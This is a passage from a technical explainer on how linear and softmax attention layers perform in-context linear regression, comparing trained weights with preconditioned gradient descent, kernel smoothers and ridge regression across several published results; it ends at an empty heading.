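The model's prediction is the label coordinate of the head's output at the query. Only the last row of the value-output path $W_O W_V$ affects that coordinate. Call this row $(u^\top, v)$, where $u$ acts on the inputs and $v$ on the label. If the query attends to the $n$ examples but not to itself, and the layer divides by $n$, then

$$\hat y = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \big(x_q^\top A x_i + (x_q^\top b)\, y_i\big)\big(u^\top x_i + v\, y_i\big).$$

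The blocks $c$ and $e$ have dropped out because they multiply the query's label, which is zero. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, multiply out the rest, which gives four terms:

| Term | What it adds to the prediction |
|---|---|
| $v\, x_q^\top A\, \frac1n \sum y_i x_i$ | The correlation between inputs and labels, which depends on $w$ |
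| $v\, (x_q^\top b)\, \frac1n \sum y_i^2$ | A quantity that is the same for $w$ and $-w$ |
| $x_q^\top A\, \frac1n \sum x_i x_i^\top u$ | Nothing about $w$, since it contains no labels |
| $(x_q^\top b)\, u^\top \frac1n \sum y_i x_i$ | The same effect as adding the matrix $b u^\top$ to $vA$ |

Only the correlation term is needed. Setting $b$ and $u$ to zero removes the other three, and with $v = 1$ the prediction is

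$$\hat y = x_q^\top A \,\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i .$$

The zero in $b$ means the head scores each example by its input alone, and the zero in $u$ means it copies only the label. The prediction is an average of the labels weighted by the scores $x_q^\top A x_i$.

### One step of gradient descent

The same formula comes out of an ordinary fitting procedure. Suppose we fit a linear model to the prompt's examples by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss. The loss and its gradient are

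$$R(w) = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla R(w) = \frac1n \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i .$$

If we start from $w = 0$, the fitted model predicts zero everywhere, so the gradient is simply $-\frac1n \sum y_i x_i$. A preconditioned step multiplies the gradient by a matrix $A$ before subtracting it:

$$w_1 = 0 - A\, \nabla R(0) = A\, \frac1n \sum_i y_i x_i .$$

The prediction $x_q^\top w_1$ exactly equals the attention layer's output. If $A = \eta I$, the step is plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. Any other $A$ changes the relative length of the step in different directions. The step happens within a single prompt and does not change the transformer's weights. Because the equality is only between outputs, other descriptions of the computation can also be consistent with it.

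A two-dimensional prompt shows what the preconditioner $A$ does. Let the hidden vector be $w = (2, -1)$, with examples $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0, 2)$, so the labels are 2 and −2. The correct answer at the query $(1, 1)$ is 1. With $A$ equal to the identity, the scores are 1 and 2, and the prediction is $(1 \cdot 2 - 2 \cdot 2)/2 = -1$, which has the wrong sign because the longer input gets too much weight. With $A = \mathrm{diag}(2, 0.5)$, the scores are 2 and 1, and the prediction is $(2 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 2)/2 = 1$.

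This second $A$ works because it undoes the spread of the inputs. Substituting $y_i = x_i^\top w$ into the formula for the step gives

$$w_1 = A S w, \qquad S = \frac1n \sum_i x_i x_i^\top ,$$

so the step recovers every $w$ only if $A = S^{-1}$. In the example, $S$ is $\mathrm{diag}(0.5, 2)$. But $S$ differs from prompt to prompt, whereas $A$ is fixed once training ends. The layer can't invert the matrix for the prompt it is given, and the best it can do is use an $A$ that suits the prompts it will typically see.

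### A construction that training finds

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave explicit weights for one such step. Their $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both the identity on the input coordinates and zero on the label coordinate, so $M$ has the identity as its $A$ block and zeros elsewhere. The value-output path reads only the label and carries the learning rate. (Their version subtracts the prediction instead of adding it and flips the sign at the end.) The construction updates the examples as well as the query. It replaces each example's label with the part that the step hasn't yet explained, so that a further layer can take a further step.

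To test whether training finds weights that implement a step of gradient descent, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on prompts with ten examples, using new prompts for every update. The inputs had ten coordinates, each uniform between −1 and 1, and the entries of $w$ came from a standard normal distribution. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent, using a learning rate tuned on 10,000 tasks. The two reached the same loss. On 10,000 further tasks, their predictions agreed almost perfectly, as did the derivatives of those predictions with respect to the query.

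Different weights could still have produced similar outputs, so they compared the weights as well. In linear attention, multiplying the interaction matrix $M$ by a number and dividing the value-output path by the same number does not change the output. They fixed this scale by dividing the trained $M$ by the mean of its diagonal. After this one correction, the trained matrices matched the construction. A model built from the average of the trained and constructed weights also had the same loss, which would be unlikely if the two sets solved the task differently.

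When von Oswald and colleagues widened the range of the inputs, the loss of both the trained layer and gradient descent rose steeply, because a learning rate tuned for one range is too large for a wider one. This shared failure is better evidence of a common update rule than shared accuracy on familiar prompts, since many good estimators would also be accurate on those prompts.

When each input and its label share one token, the model doesn't have to learn to pair them. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer model with inputs and labels as separate tokens. Its first layer needed a softmax and appeared to learn to copy each label next to its input, much as a previous-token head would. The model then matched a single gradient step, though it took about ten times as long to train.

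### The best fixed preconditioner

All ten coordinates in that experiment had the same variance, so a multiple of the identity was the natural choice for $A$. It works poorly when the variances differ. In a long prompt, $S$ is close to the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the inputs, so a plain step returns roughly $\eta \Sigma w$, which gives too much weight to the directions in which the inputs vary most.

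In 2023 Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out the best possible weights for this case. They assumed that the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, whose eigenvalues are $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, and that the entries of $w$ are independent standard normals. They proved that the training loss of a one-layer linear transformer has a global minimum with all the zero blocks described above. At this minimum $A$ has the same eigenvectors as $\Sigma$, and its eigenvalues are

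$$a_i = \frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac1n \sum_k \lambda_k},$$

up to the rescaling between $M$ and the value-output path.

The formula takes only a few lines if we assume the zero blocks. The error at the query is $x_q^\top (AS - I) w$. Averaging its square over $x_q$ and $w$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\, \mathrm{tr}\big[\Sigma\, (AS - I)(AS - I)^\top\big],$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is quadratic in $A$, and its derivative is zero when $A\, \mathbb{E}[S^2] = \mathbb{E}[S]$. For Gaussian inputs,

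$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \Sigma, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S^2] = \frac{n+1}{n} \Sigma^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n} \Sigma ,$$

and solving for $A$ gives the eigenvalues above. If $S$ were the same in every prompt, $\mathbb{E}[S^2]$ would be $\Sigma^2$ and the answer would be $\Sigma^{-1}$. The additional terms come from chance differences between prompts. The harder part of the theorem is to show that no other setting of the remaining blocks does better.

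*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024) independently proves the matching result for noisy labels and inputs of equal variance. It also explains why the optimum is a gradient step rather than least squares. The training loss falls as the layer's predictions approach those of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), which is the best estimator when labels are noisy. Ridge regression requires inverting a matrix built from the prompt, but one layer of linear attention can only add and multiply the prompt's entries, and the closest it can get is a single gradient step. The same step remains optimal when the labels come from a random neural network instead of a linear function, so finding it in the weights is little evidence of what kind of function produced the training labels. *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*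 (2024) shows that the best attention layer still matches the best preconditioned step when the inputs and $w$ both have general covariances.

### The formula for variances of 1 and 4

If two input coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 1 and 4, then $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$ and its eigenvalues sum to 5. With ten examples per prompt, the first diagonal entry of $A$ is $1/(1.1 + 0.5) = 0.625$ and the second is $1/(4.4 + 0.5) \approx 0.204$.

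| Examples per prompt | Entry for variance 1 | Entry for variance 4 | Percentage of the inverse variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.077 | 14% and 31% |
| 10 | 0.625 | 0.204 | 62.5% and 82% |
| 100 | 0.943 | 0.245 | 94% and 98% |
| No limit | 1 | 0.25 | 100% and 100% |

Short prompts shrink both entries because the correlations $\frac1n \sum y_i x_i$ are noisy, and the entry for the low-variance coordinate shrinks more because its correlation has more noise relative to signal. With ten examples, the part of the correlation that reliably reflects $w$ in the first, low-variance coordinate has a mean square of 1, and the chance part has a mean square of 0.6. Two thirds of this noise comes from the second coordinate, which contributes more to the labels. The best multiplier is therefore $1/1.6 = 0.625$ of the full inverse. In the second coordinate, the two mean squares are 16 and 3.6,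 so the best multiplier is $16/19.6$, or 82%, of the full inverse.

Statisticians call this kind of shrinkage regularisation. It biases predictions towards zero but makes them less sensitive to a small sample. Ahn and colleagues interpret the term $\frac1n \sum \lambda_k$ as a regulariser that matters most when prompts are short and the inputs have high variance. In the example, the shrunken $A$ has a mean squared error of 1.11 with ten examples, compared with 1.5 for the full inverse covariance and 5 for always predicting zero. The trained layer behaves like a regression method, but it is much less accurate here than least squares, which would have no error because the labels are noise-free and ten examples are more than enough to determine two coefficients.

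Label noise increases the shrinkage. In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) derive the optimum for label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ when each entry of $w$ has variance $\psi^2$. The noise adds $\sigma^2/\psi^2$ to the sum of the eigenvalues in the solution. With both variances equal to 1 and ten examples, the entries fall from 0.625 and 0.204 to 0.588 and 0.2.

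$A$ depends on the distribution of $w$ across training tasks as well as on the input covariance. If $w$ has covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ instead of the identity, every input direction contributes equally to the labels, and the same calculation gives $A = \Sigma^{-1} / (1 + (d+1)/n)$. With ten examples, the diagonal entries are 0.769 and 0.192, each 77% of the corresponding inverse variance.

$A$ depends on the input covariance, the prompt length, the noise level and the spread of $w$. These are all properties of the training distribution, so the interaction matrix stores what the training tasks have in common. The current $w$ enters the prediction only through $\frac1n \sum y_i x_i$, which the layer computes afresh for each prompt.

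### Whether training reaches the optimum

Training might not reach the global minimum, because the prediction multiplies entries of $M$ by entries of the value-output path, which makes the loss non-convex. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to the minimum that Ahn and colleagues had described, given an unlimited supply of prompts. The proof requires a sufficiently small starting point in which the blocks $b$ and $u$ are zero, and they stay at zero throughout training. It also treats $M$ as one free matrix, not as two separately trained factors.

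Their theorem also fixes the scale of each matrix. In the case with ten examples per prompt, the trained $M$ has entries of about 0.771 and 0.252, and the value-output path multiplies the labels by 0.811. Only the products, 0.625 and 0.204, affect predictions. The second product is 18% below that coordinate's inverse variance of 0.25, but this shrinkage isn't visible from $M$ alone, because its second entry is almost exactly 0.25. The ratio between the entries of $M$ can be interpreted on its own, but their absolute size requires looking at the value-output path too.

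Real training uses a finite number of prompts. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* solves exactly for the training path in this case, for a layer with about $d^2$ trainable weights. With fewer prompts than weights, the data leave some directions in weight space undetermined. Wu and colleagues bound the additional error from training on $T$ tasks. This error falls roughly as $d^2/T$ in the worst case, but it can be much smaller when a few directions account for most of the variance in the inputs. A trained $A$ therefore needn't match the formula closely if the training set was small.

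The length of the training prompts has a more lasting effect. Let $m$ be the number of examples in a test prompt, while $n$ remains the number used in training. Zhang and colleagues show that, apart from factors that depend on the dimension and the covariance, the layer's error exceeds that of the best linear predictor by at most order $1/m + 1/n^2$. Longer test prompts don't reduce the $1/n^2$ term. Suppose we train the layer from the example on ten-example prompts and then give it an unlimited number of examples. $S$ becomes exactly $\Sigma$, but the layer still multiplies by the shrunken $A$, so it estimates the two coefficients as $0.625\,w_1$ and $0.816\,w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ now stand for the entries of $w$. This shrinkage reduces error on ten-example prompts, but $A$ is fixed after training, so the layer applies the same shrinkage to longer prompts.

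Wu and colleagues compare the layer with optimally tuned ridge regression, assuming the labels contain at least about as much noise as signal. The two have errors of the same order if test prompts, of length $m$, are about as long as training prompts, of length $n$. If test prompts are much shorter, the layer can do considerably worse. For inputs whose variances fall as $1, 1/4, 1/9$ and so on, its excess error exceeds that of ridge regression by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{n/m}$. Wu and colleagues describe the layer as nearly Bayes optimal, which is compatible with its performing poorly against least squares in the noise-free example, because noise limits the accuracy of every estimator and so masks the error caused by a fixed preconditioner.

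### Which distribution shifts the layer survives

Since the optimal $A$ is known, the effect of changing the prompts follows from the formula. Zhang and colleagues consider three kinds of change, all for a layer trained and tested on long prompts, so $A$ is close to $\Sigma^{-1}$.

Changing the relationship between inputs and labels does little harm. The layer works for any $w$, even one far larger than those in training, and independent noise in the labels averages out. If the labels are a nonlinear function of the inputs, the layer's predictions approach those of the best linear fit. Changing only the distribution of the query is also harmless, because the estimate of $w$ doesn't depend on the query.

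If the distribution of all the inputs changes, however, $A$ no longer cancels $S$. Multiplying every input in the prompt by $c$ multiplies both the covariance and the ratio of the prediction to the right answer by $c^2$, so doubling the inputs makes the prediction four times too large. The layer can also be wrong when the total variance stays the same. If it trained on variances of 1 and 4 and gets inputs with variances of 4 and 1, it estimates the coefficients as $4w_1$ and $0.25w_2$. Least squares would get both cases right, because it uses the covariance of the inputs in the prompt. These tests therefore distinguish the layer's algorithm from least squares, even though their predictions are similar on the training distribution.

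A single layer still fails when it is trained on many different covariances. Zhang and colleagues drew a new variance for each coordinate of each prompt from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Even with unlimited prompt length, the average prediction was a third of the right answer. The layer has to use the same $A$ for every prompt, and the best compromise is the mean of the squared variances divided by the mean of their cubes, which is $2/6$. Prompts with large variances dominate this compromise because mistakes on them add the most to the loss.

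The tolerance for new tasks also has limits, which depend on the training tasks. Suppose the inputs have unit variance but the entries of $w$ have variances $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_d$. The calculation above then gives

$$a_i = \frac{\omega_i}{\frac{n+1}{n}\omega_i + \frac1n \sum_k \omega_k} .$$

A direction that no training task used has $\omega_i = 0$, so its entry in $A$ is zero and the layer ignores that direction at test time, however clearly the examples reveal it. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for tasks drawn from several low-dimensional subspaces. The trained layer generalises to every $w$ in the combined span of those subspaces, including mixtures that never occurred in training, but not to any $w$ outside it. Mixtures work because $A$ depends on the tasks only through their overall covariance,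 as the formula shows. If half the training tasks use only the first coordinate and the other half only the second, the layer learns the same $A$ as if the tasks had used both at once.

Letey and colleagues show that when the number of training tasks is limited, the alignment between training and test tasks matters even for test tasks within the span of the training tasks. More varied training tasks lower the error if the test tasks lie mainly in directions that were prominent in training, but can raise it if the test tasks lie in weak directions. Their measure of alignment also predicted the error of nonlinear transformers trained on the same kind of regression.

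*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) proves that softmax attention comes close to the linear result when prompts are long, but models with many layers can handle some changes in the inputs that a single fixed $A$ can't. Zhang and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional regression. Those trained with one fixed covariance stayed accurate under moderate changes in the input variances, but not under large ones. Training on random covariances improved the results at high variance, but the models were still less accurate than least squares when the test variances were nine times those in training. Their errors also jumped when test prompts were longer than any in training, probably because training had never updated the position vectors for the extra positions.

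## Whether a matching matrix shows that the model runs gradient descent

The claim that a transformer runs gradient descent can mean that its weights match weights constructed to carry out gradient descent, that its predictions match those of gradient descent on prompts like those in training, or, in a model with several layers, that the residual stream after each layer matches the result of each successive step. For one layer of linear attention, von Oswald and colleagues found that both the weights and the predictions matched. A single layer has no intermediate results to compare, so the remaining disagreement is about how to describe one formula.

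### One formula, several descriptions

The trained layer's prediction, $x_q^\top A \frac1n \sum y_i x_i$, is one preconditioned step from $w = 0$. Moving $x_q^\top A$ inside the sum gives

$$\hat y = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n (x_q^\top A x_i)\, y_i .$$

This is a linear smoother, which predicts by weighting the known labels according to how similar their inputs are to the query. $A$ is then a learned measure of similarity, and the calculation involves no gradient.

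When the entries of $w$ are independent standard normals, the formula can also be described in a third way, as ridge regression with a stored covariance in place of the prompt's own. Ridge regression multiplies the correlations by the inverse of $S + \rho I$, where $S$ is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ over the prompt and $\rho$ is the penalty. The layer multiplies the same correlations by $A$, and the best $A$ is the inverse of $\frac{n+1}{n}\Sigma + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n} I$.

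No prompt can distinguish a layer that takes a gradient step from one that acts as a smoother, because the two descriptions refer to the same function. For other models, the gradient-step description suggests that more layers should take more steps, while the smoother description suggests that a softmax head should be another smoother.

The gradient description is also informative only if the preconditioning matrix $A$ is the same for every prompt. For any nonzero gradient $g$ and any estimate $\hat w$, some $A$ satisfies $\hat w = -A g$, so if $A$ could change freely from prompt to prompt, every estimator would count as one preconditioned step. In the trained model, the weights determine $A$, so it does not vary with the prompt.

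### Inputs that leave the matrix undetermined

A comparison of weights assumes that the training data determine them. Suppose that every input has two equal coordinates, so $x_i = (a_i, a_i)$. The score is then

$$x_i^\top M x_j = a_i a_j\,(m_{11} + m_{12} + m_{21} + m_{22}),$$

and only the sum of the four entries matters. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

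give identical scores on every such prompt. An analyst would probably take the identity for plain gradient descent and the last matrix for something involving a rotation, but the data can't favour either. In general, if every input is a combination of the columns of a matrix $B$, only the effective matrix $B^\top M B$ affects the scores. In this example it is a single number.

Training doesn't determine the rest. If gradient descent trains $M$ as one free matrix, each example contributes a multiple of $x_i x_j^\top$ to the gradient, and all four entries of that product are equal. The entries of $M$ therefore change by the same amount, and the differences between them stay as they were at random initialisation. Someone looking at a heat map of the trained matrix could mistake those differences for something the model learned. Comparing $B^\top M B$ with the construction avoids this mistake.

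Ordinary regression prompts also don't determine the entries that multiply the query's zero label. He, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* that the optimiser still changes them during training. These entries can therefore end up with values that look meaningful.

### Several layers and GD++

With more than one layer, whether the intermediate results match those of gradient descent is a separate question. Ahn and colleagues studied linear transformers with most weights fixed at zero, so that each layer's $M$ contains only an input block $A_\ell$ and its value-output path copies only labels. They proved that $L$ such layers compute exactly $L$ preconditioned gradient descent steps from zero, with $A_\ell$ as the preconditioner of step $\ell$. As in the one-layer construction, each layer passes on the unexplained part of every label. Training determines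 only the matrices $A_\ell$, and the intermediate results match for every choice of them because the imposed zeros prevent the layers from computing anything else.

In an experiment by Ahn and colleagues, a three-layer model received 20 examples with five coordinates each, whose variances along the principal directions ranged from 0.0625 to 1. The vector $w$ had covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. Apart from the sign convention, the trained matrices were close to $0.69\,\Sigma^{-1}$, $0.42\,\Sigma^{-1}$ and $1.7\,\Sigma^{-1}$. The theory predicts multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$, but only as points where the training gradient is zero or arbitrarily small. Ahn and colleagues did not prove that these points are global minima, and they showed that the loss can have several critical points.

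The numbers show why final predictions say little about the steps. After a change of coordinates that makes $\Sigma$ the identity, the remaining error in $w$ is

$$(I - 0.69\,S)(I - 0.42\,S)(I - 1.7\,S)\, w$$

up to sign. The three factors commute, so the layers could take these steps in any order and make the same final prediction. In a direction where $S$ equals 2, the trained order multiplies the error by −0.38, then 0.16, then −2.4, which leaves about 15% of it. Taking the largest step first would more than double the error before the other steps reduced it. The product is also a cubic polynomial in $S$, so one could equally describe the model as a polynomial approximation to regression, with step sizes that keep the cubic small over the values of $S$ in typical prompts.

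If the value-output path can also change the inputs, each trained layer takes its gradient step and also replaces every input $x$ with roughly $(I - \gamma S)x$. Von Oswald and colleagues had observed this in trained models and named the combined algorithm GD++. In Ahn and colleagues' three-layer version, the blocks that change the inputs were close to 0.90 and 0.56 times the identity in the first two layers. The gradient steps again used multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$ and grew from layer to layer.

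Suppose $S = \mathrm{diag}(0.5, 2)$ and $\gamma = 0.25$. The operation multiplies the two coordinates by 0.875 and 0.5, so their mean squares become 0.38 and 0.5. The ratio of the larger to the smaller falls from 4 to 1.3, so one step size now suits both directions. This correction uses the covariance of the current prompt, which a single layer's fixed preconditioner can't use.

It also makes GD++ much faster than ordinary gradient descent. Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that GD++ can reach an error of $\epsilon$ in order $\log \kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $S$. Ordinary gradient descent with a constant step size needs a number of steps roughly proportional to $\kappa$. The double logarithm is typical of second-order methods such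 as Newton's, which use curvature as well as slope. Vladymyrov and colleagues suggest that this may explain why other researchers had found trained transformers performing like Newton's method.

### Noise that varies between prompts

Vladymyrov and colleagues then made the regression problem harder by giving each prompt its own noise level, which the best estimator has to account for. Each prompt had 20 examples with ten coordinates. They drew the standard deviation of the label noise uniformly between 0 and a maximum, which they varied up to 7. They trained single-head linear transformers with one to seven layers, using full matrices, diagonal matrices, or the still more restricted weights of GD++.

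A diagonal $M$ has two numbers in this task, one for all the input coordinates and one for the label. GD++ sets the label number to zero, so its scores don't depend on the labels. The other models could use it. Combined with a value-output path that copies labels, the label number rescales each label by $1 + c \sum y_i^2$. If $c$ is negative, labels shrink more when they are large, as they tend to be in noisy prompts. The best estimate requires this kind of shrinkage. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares solution by roughly $n/(n + \sigma^2)$, which with 20 examples is 0.95 for a noise level of 1 and 0.44 for a level of 5. The label number can also change the inputs, which makes the next gradient step smaller as the unexplained part of the labels grows.

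GD++ did about as well as ridge regression with one constant noise estimate. The full and diagonal models did much better. With four layers and a maximum noise level of 4 or more, they beat ridge regression that estimated the noise separately for each prompt. With five or more layers, they matched or beat a version of that method with two additional tuned parameters. An estimator that used gradient descent for both the noise and the regression needed about 100 iterations to match the untuned version.

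Whether this algorithm is gradient descent depends on how broadly the term is defined. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that the prediction of any linear transformer, at any layer, is linear in the query, with coefficients computed from the examples. A coefficient vector that changes from layer to layer is therefore not evidence for a particular algorithm. In the diagonal case, the updates resemble gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. But the matrices that act as step sizes depend on the prompt, which makes the description less restrictive and so less informative.

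They also recorded the prediction after every layer. With GD++, the loss fell steadily from the second layer onwards, but the first layer did not reduce it in models with more than two layers. In the full and diagonal models, the loss fell sharply at the first and last layers and changed unevenly in between. They suggest that the middle layers store information in the input coordinates for the last layer to use. The idea that each layer performs one step that improves the prediction fits these models poorly.

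### Softmax heads

He and colleagues trained one layer of softmax attention on prompts with 40 examples, five coordinates and noise of variance 0.1. In every head, the input block of $M$ was a multiple of the identity, $\omega I$, and the value-output path copied only the label, multiplied by a number $\mu$. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction has the same form, but the trained layer's algorithm depended on the number of heads.

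With one head, $\omega$ was about 0.52 and $\mu$ about 1.42. The prediction is then 1.42 times a weighted average of the labels, which is a kernel smoother of the Nadaraya-Watson type. With two heads, one had $\omega \approx 0.13$ and $\mu \approx 3.5$, and the other had nearly the same values with the signs reversed. The following weights come from three examples with $x_i^\top x_q$ equal to 2, 0 and −1, before multiplication by $\mu$:

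| Product with the query | 2 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head, $\omega = 0.52$ | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Two heads, $\omega = \pm 0.13$ | 0.14 | −0.03 | −0.11 |

The single head gives a positive weight even to the example that points away from the query. The pair gives weights almost proportional to the products minus their mean, because $e^s \approx 1 + s$ when $s$ is small. Writing $\gamma$ for the common size of $\omega$ and $\bar x$ for the average input, we get

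$$\hat y \approx \frac{2\mu\gamma}{n} \sum_i y_i\,(x_i - \bar x)^\top x_q .$$

This is one gradient step on centred inputs. Its learning rate, $2\mu\gamma$, was 0.887 in the trained model, and the theory gives 0.879. Both a smoother and an approximate gradient step can therefore have an input block proportional to the identity. Telling them apart requires knowing the size of $M$ and whether there is a second head with the opposite sign.

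Individual heads are hard to interpret for the same reason. In a four-head model, one head was positive, two negative heads together replaced the single negative head of the two-head model, and one contributed almost nothing, yet both models computed nearly the same function. The size of $\gamma$ also depended partly on the learning rate and the length of training, because the loss barely changes when $\gamma$ falls and $\mu$ rises to compensate. When the inputs were correlated, a positive definite matrix replaced the identity, with opposite signs in the two heads, and together the heads approximated a preconditioned gradient descent step.

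He and colleagues also tested their models on prompts of 10 to 100 examples. Softmax and linear attention had seemed to implement similar algorithms at the training length of 40 examples. On longer prompts, the error of softmax attention kept falling, because the softmax normalises its weights for any length. The error of linear attention, which had the training length built into its scale, began to rise.

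*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) extends the gradient reading to classification. Its inputs lie on a sphere, and each belongs to the class with the closest hidden prototype. One gradient step from zero on the cross-entropy loss gives each class a score equal to the sum of $x_i^\top x_q$ over its examples, multiplied by the learning rate and divided by $n$. Replacing $x_i^\top x_q$ with a Gaussian kernel, a similarity that falls off with distance, gives one step in a much larger space of functions. For inputs of length 1, this kernel is proportional to $e^{x_i^\top x_q/\sigma^2}$, which softmax attention computes if the input block of $M$ is a multiple of the identity. The size of $M$ then sets the kernel's width, $\sigma$.

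The softmax also divides each example's weight by the total over all examples. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this as a learning rate that adapts to the context and becomes smaller when many examples lie near the query. This learning rate depends on the query as well as the examples, whereas an ordinary gradient step fits one function that applies to every query. The same expression is also a similarity-weighted vote among the examples, which needs no learning rate. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge a resemblance to non-parametric methods. They compared trained models with the gradient step using losses, class probabilities and the sensitivity of outputs to the query. These comparisons test which function the model computes, and both descriptions give the same function, so the results can't distinguish between them.

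### One matrix shared by every layer

If each layer takes a gradient step, it seems natural to use the same weights in all of them. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, works out the best shared matrix for uncorrelated inputs of unit variance and noise-free labels. With two layers and two input coordinates, the best $A$ is a multiple of the identity for prompts of fewer than 15 examples. From 15 examples onwards, there are two equally good solutions, each with an antisymmetric part:

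$$A = \begin{pmatrix} a & k \\ -k & a \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and its transpose, with } k \neq 0 .$$

A single prompt shows how this part can help. Let $S = \mathrm{diag}(0.5, 2)$. Two steps with $A = 0.8\,I$ leave 36% of the error in each coefficient, because one step size is too small for the first direction and too large for the second. With $a = 0.8$ and $k = 0.6$, the error after one step is

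$$(I - AS)\,w = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -1.2 \\ 0.3 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} w ,$$

up to sign, and the square of this matrix is zero. Two identical steps therefore give the exact answer. Without weight sharing, the model could get the same result from two steps of different sizes. The matrix also works for any rotated version of this $S$, because two-dimensional rotations commute.

The antisymmetric part fits poorly with both descriptions of the layer. For an antisymmetric $K$, the product $g^\top K g$ is always zero, so $K$ moves the estimate at right angles to the gradient $g$ and doesn't lower the loss to first order. A textbook preconditioner is symmetric. A kernel smoother also needs a symmetric measure of similarity, but here the score for two inputs can depend on which is the query and which is the key. Ott notes that earlier statements of the equivalence with gradient descent left out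 a transpose, an error that makes no difference when $A$ is symmetric.

In numerical experiments, Ott found the same transition in larger models. A fitted formula puts the critical number of examples at

$$6.95 + 0.45\,d + 12.67\,\frac{d^{1.44}}{L^{2.43}}$$

for $d$ coordinates and $L$ layers. It was wrong by about one example on average and by 5.4 at worst. With six coordinates, going from two layers to four lowered the threshold from 39 examples to 15. These results assume that most weights are fixed at zero, and in preliminary checks the antisymmetric part disappeared without that restriction. Ott also compared two language models, BERT and ALBERT, of which only ALBERT shares weights between layers, and found no significant difference in their antisymmetric parts.

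### Tasks that are not centred on zero

The equivalence so far is with a gradient step from $w = 0$, which suits tasks whose coefficients average zero. Consider a task with a single coefficient of mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1, where each prompt contains ten noise-free examples with inputs of unit variance. A step from zero with the best fixed learning rate has a mean squared error of about 4.2, because the whole estimate is proportional to $S$, which varies by chance between prompts. A step from 5 with the same rate has an error below 0.002. A single linear-attention layer with a zero in the query's label coordinate can't start from 5, because every term in its output is a sum over the examples.

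*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that transformers with several layers can implement preconditioned gradient descent from any starting vector. It contrasts this with earlier constructions, in which linear transformers started only from zero and a single layer needed a multilayer perceptron to start elsewhere. The theorem shows that such weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds a starting vector suited to the tasks. It also lets the gradient descent description fit more behaviour, because an analyst can now choose a starting vector as well as a matrix for each layer. Fitting these choices to one set of predictions is weak evidence that the model runs gradient descent unless the same choices also predict its behaviour on other prompts.

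### Data from a time series

In all these tasks the examples in a prompt are independent, unlike successive words in a text. Vladarean, Zhang and Sra (2026), in *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers*, trained one linear-attention layer on sequences of 30 numbers, each a noisy measurement of a hidden state that evolves according to a matrix specific to that sequence. Each token contains $s$ successive measurements as its input and the next measurement as its label.

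For a window of one, they proved that the optimal $M$ has a single nonzero entry and that the layer takes one gradient step towards predicting each measurement from the one before. For a window of two, training gave approximately

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.91 & 0 & -2.35 \\ 0 & -0.78 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (u^\top, v) = (1.31,\ 0,\ -1.94),$$

where $(u^\top, v)$ is the row of the value-output path that produces the prediction. The entries −2.35 and 1.31 lie in the blocks $b$ and $u$, both of which are zero in the solution for independent examples. This layer doesn't take a plain gradient step. The zeros that remain form a checkerboard, which reflects a symmetry of the training data: a system matrix and its negative were equally likely.

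Vladarean and colleagues compare the result to two steps of the preconditioned conjugate gradient method, which chooses each new direction using earlier ones. That method combines the directions $A g$ and $A S A g$, where $g$ is the correlation $\frac1n \sum y_i x_i$. The trained layer combines $A g$, $A S u$ and the additional vector $b$, so the analogy requires $A S u$ to point roughly the same way as $A S A g$. For a window of four, the cosine between them was 0.88 in one experiment and 0.93 in another. However, these calculations used averages of $S$ and $g$ over 16,000 sequences, and $u$ is fixed in the weights, so it can't adapt to each sequence. Vladarean and colleagues interpret $b$ as the kind of correction found in generalisations of the method, which also allow an asymmetric $A$, and they call the evidence preliminary.

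### Claims about language models

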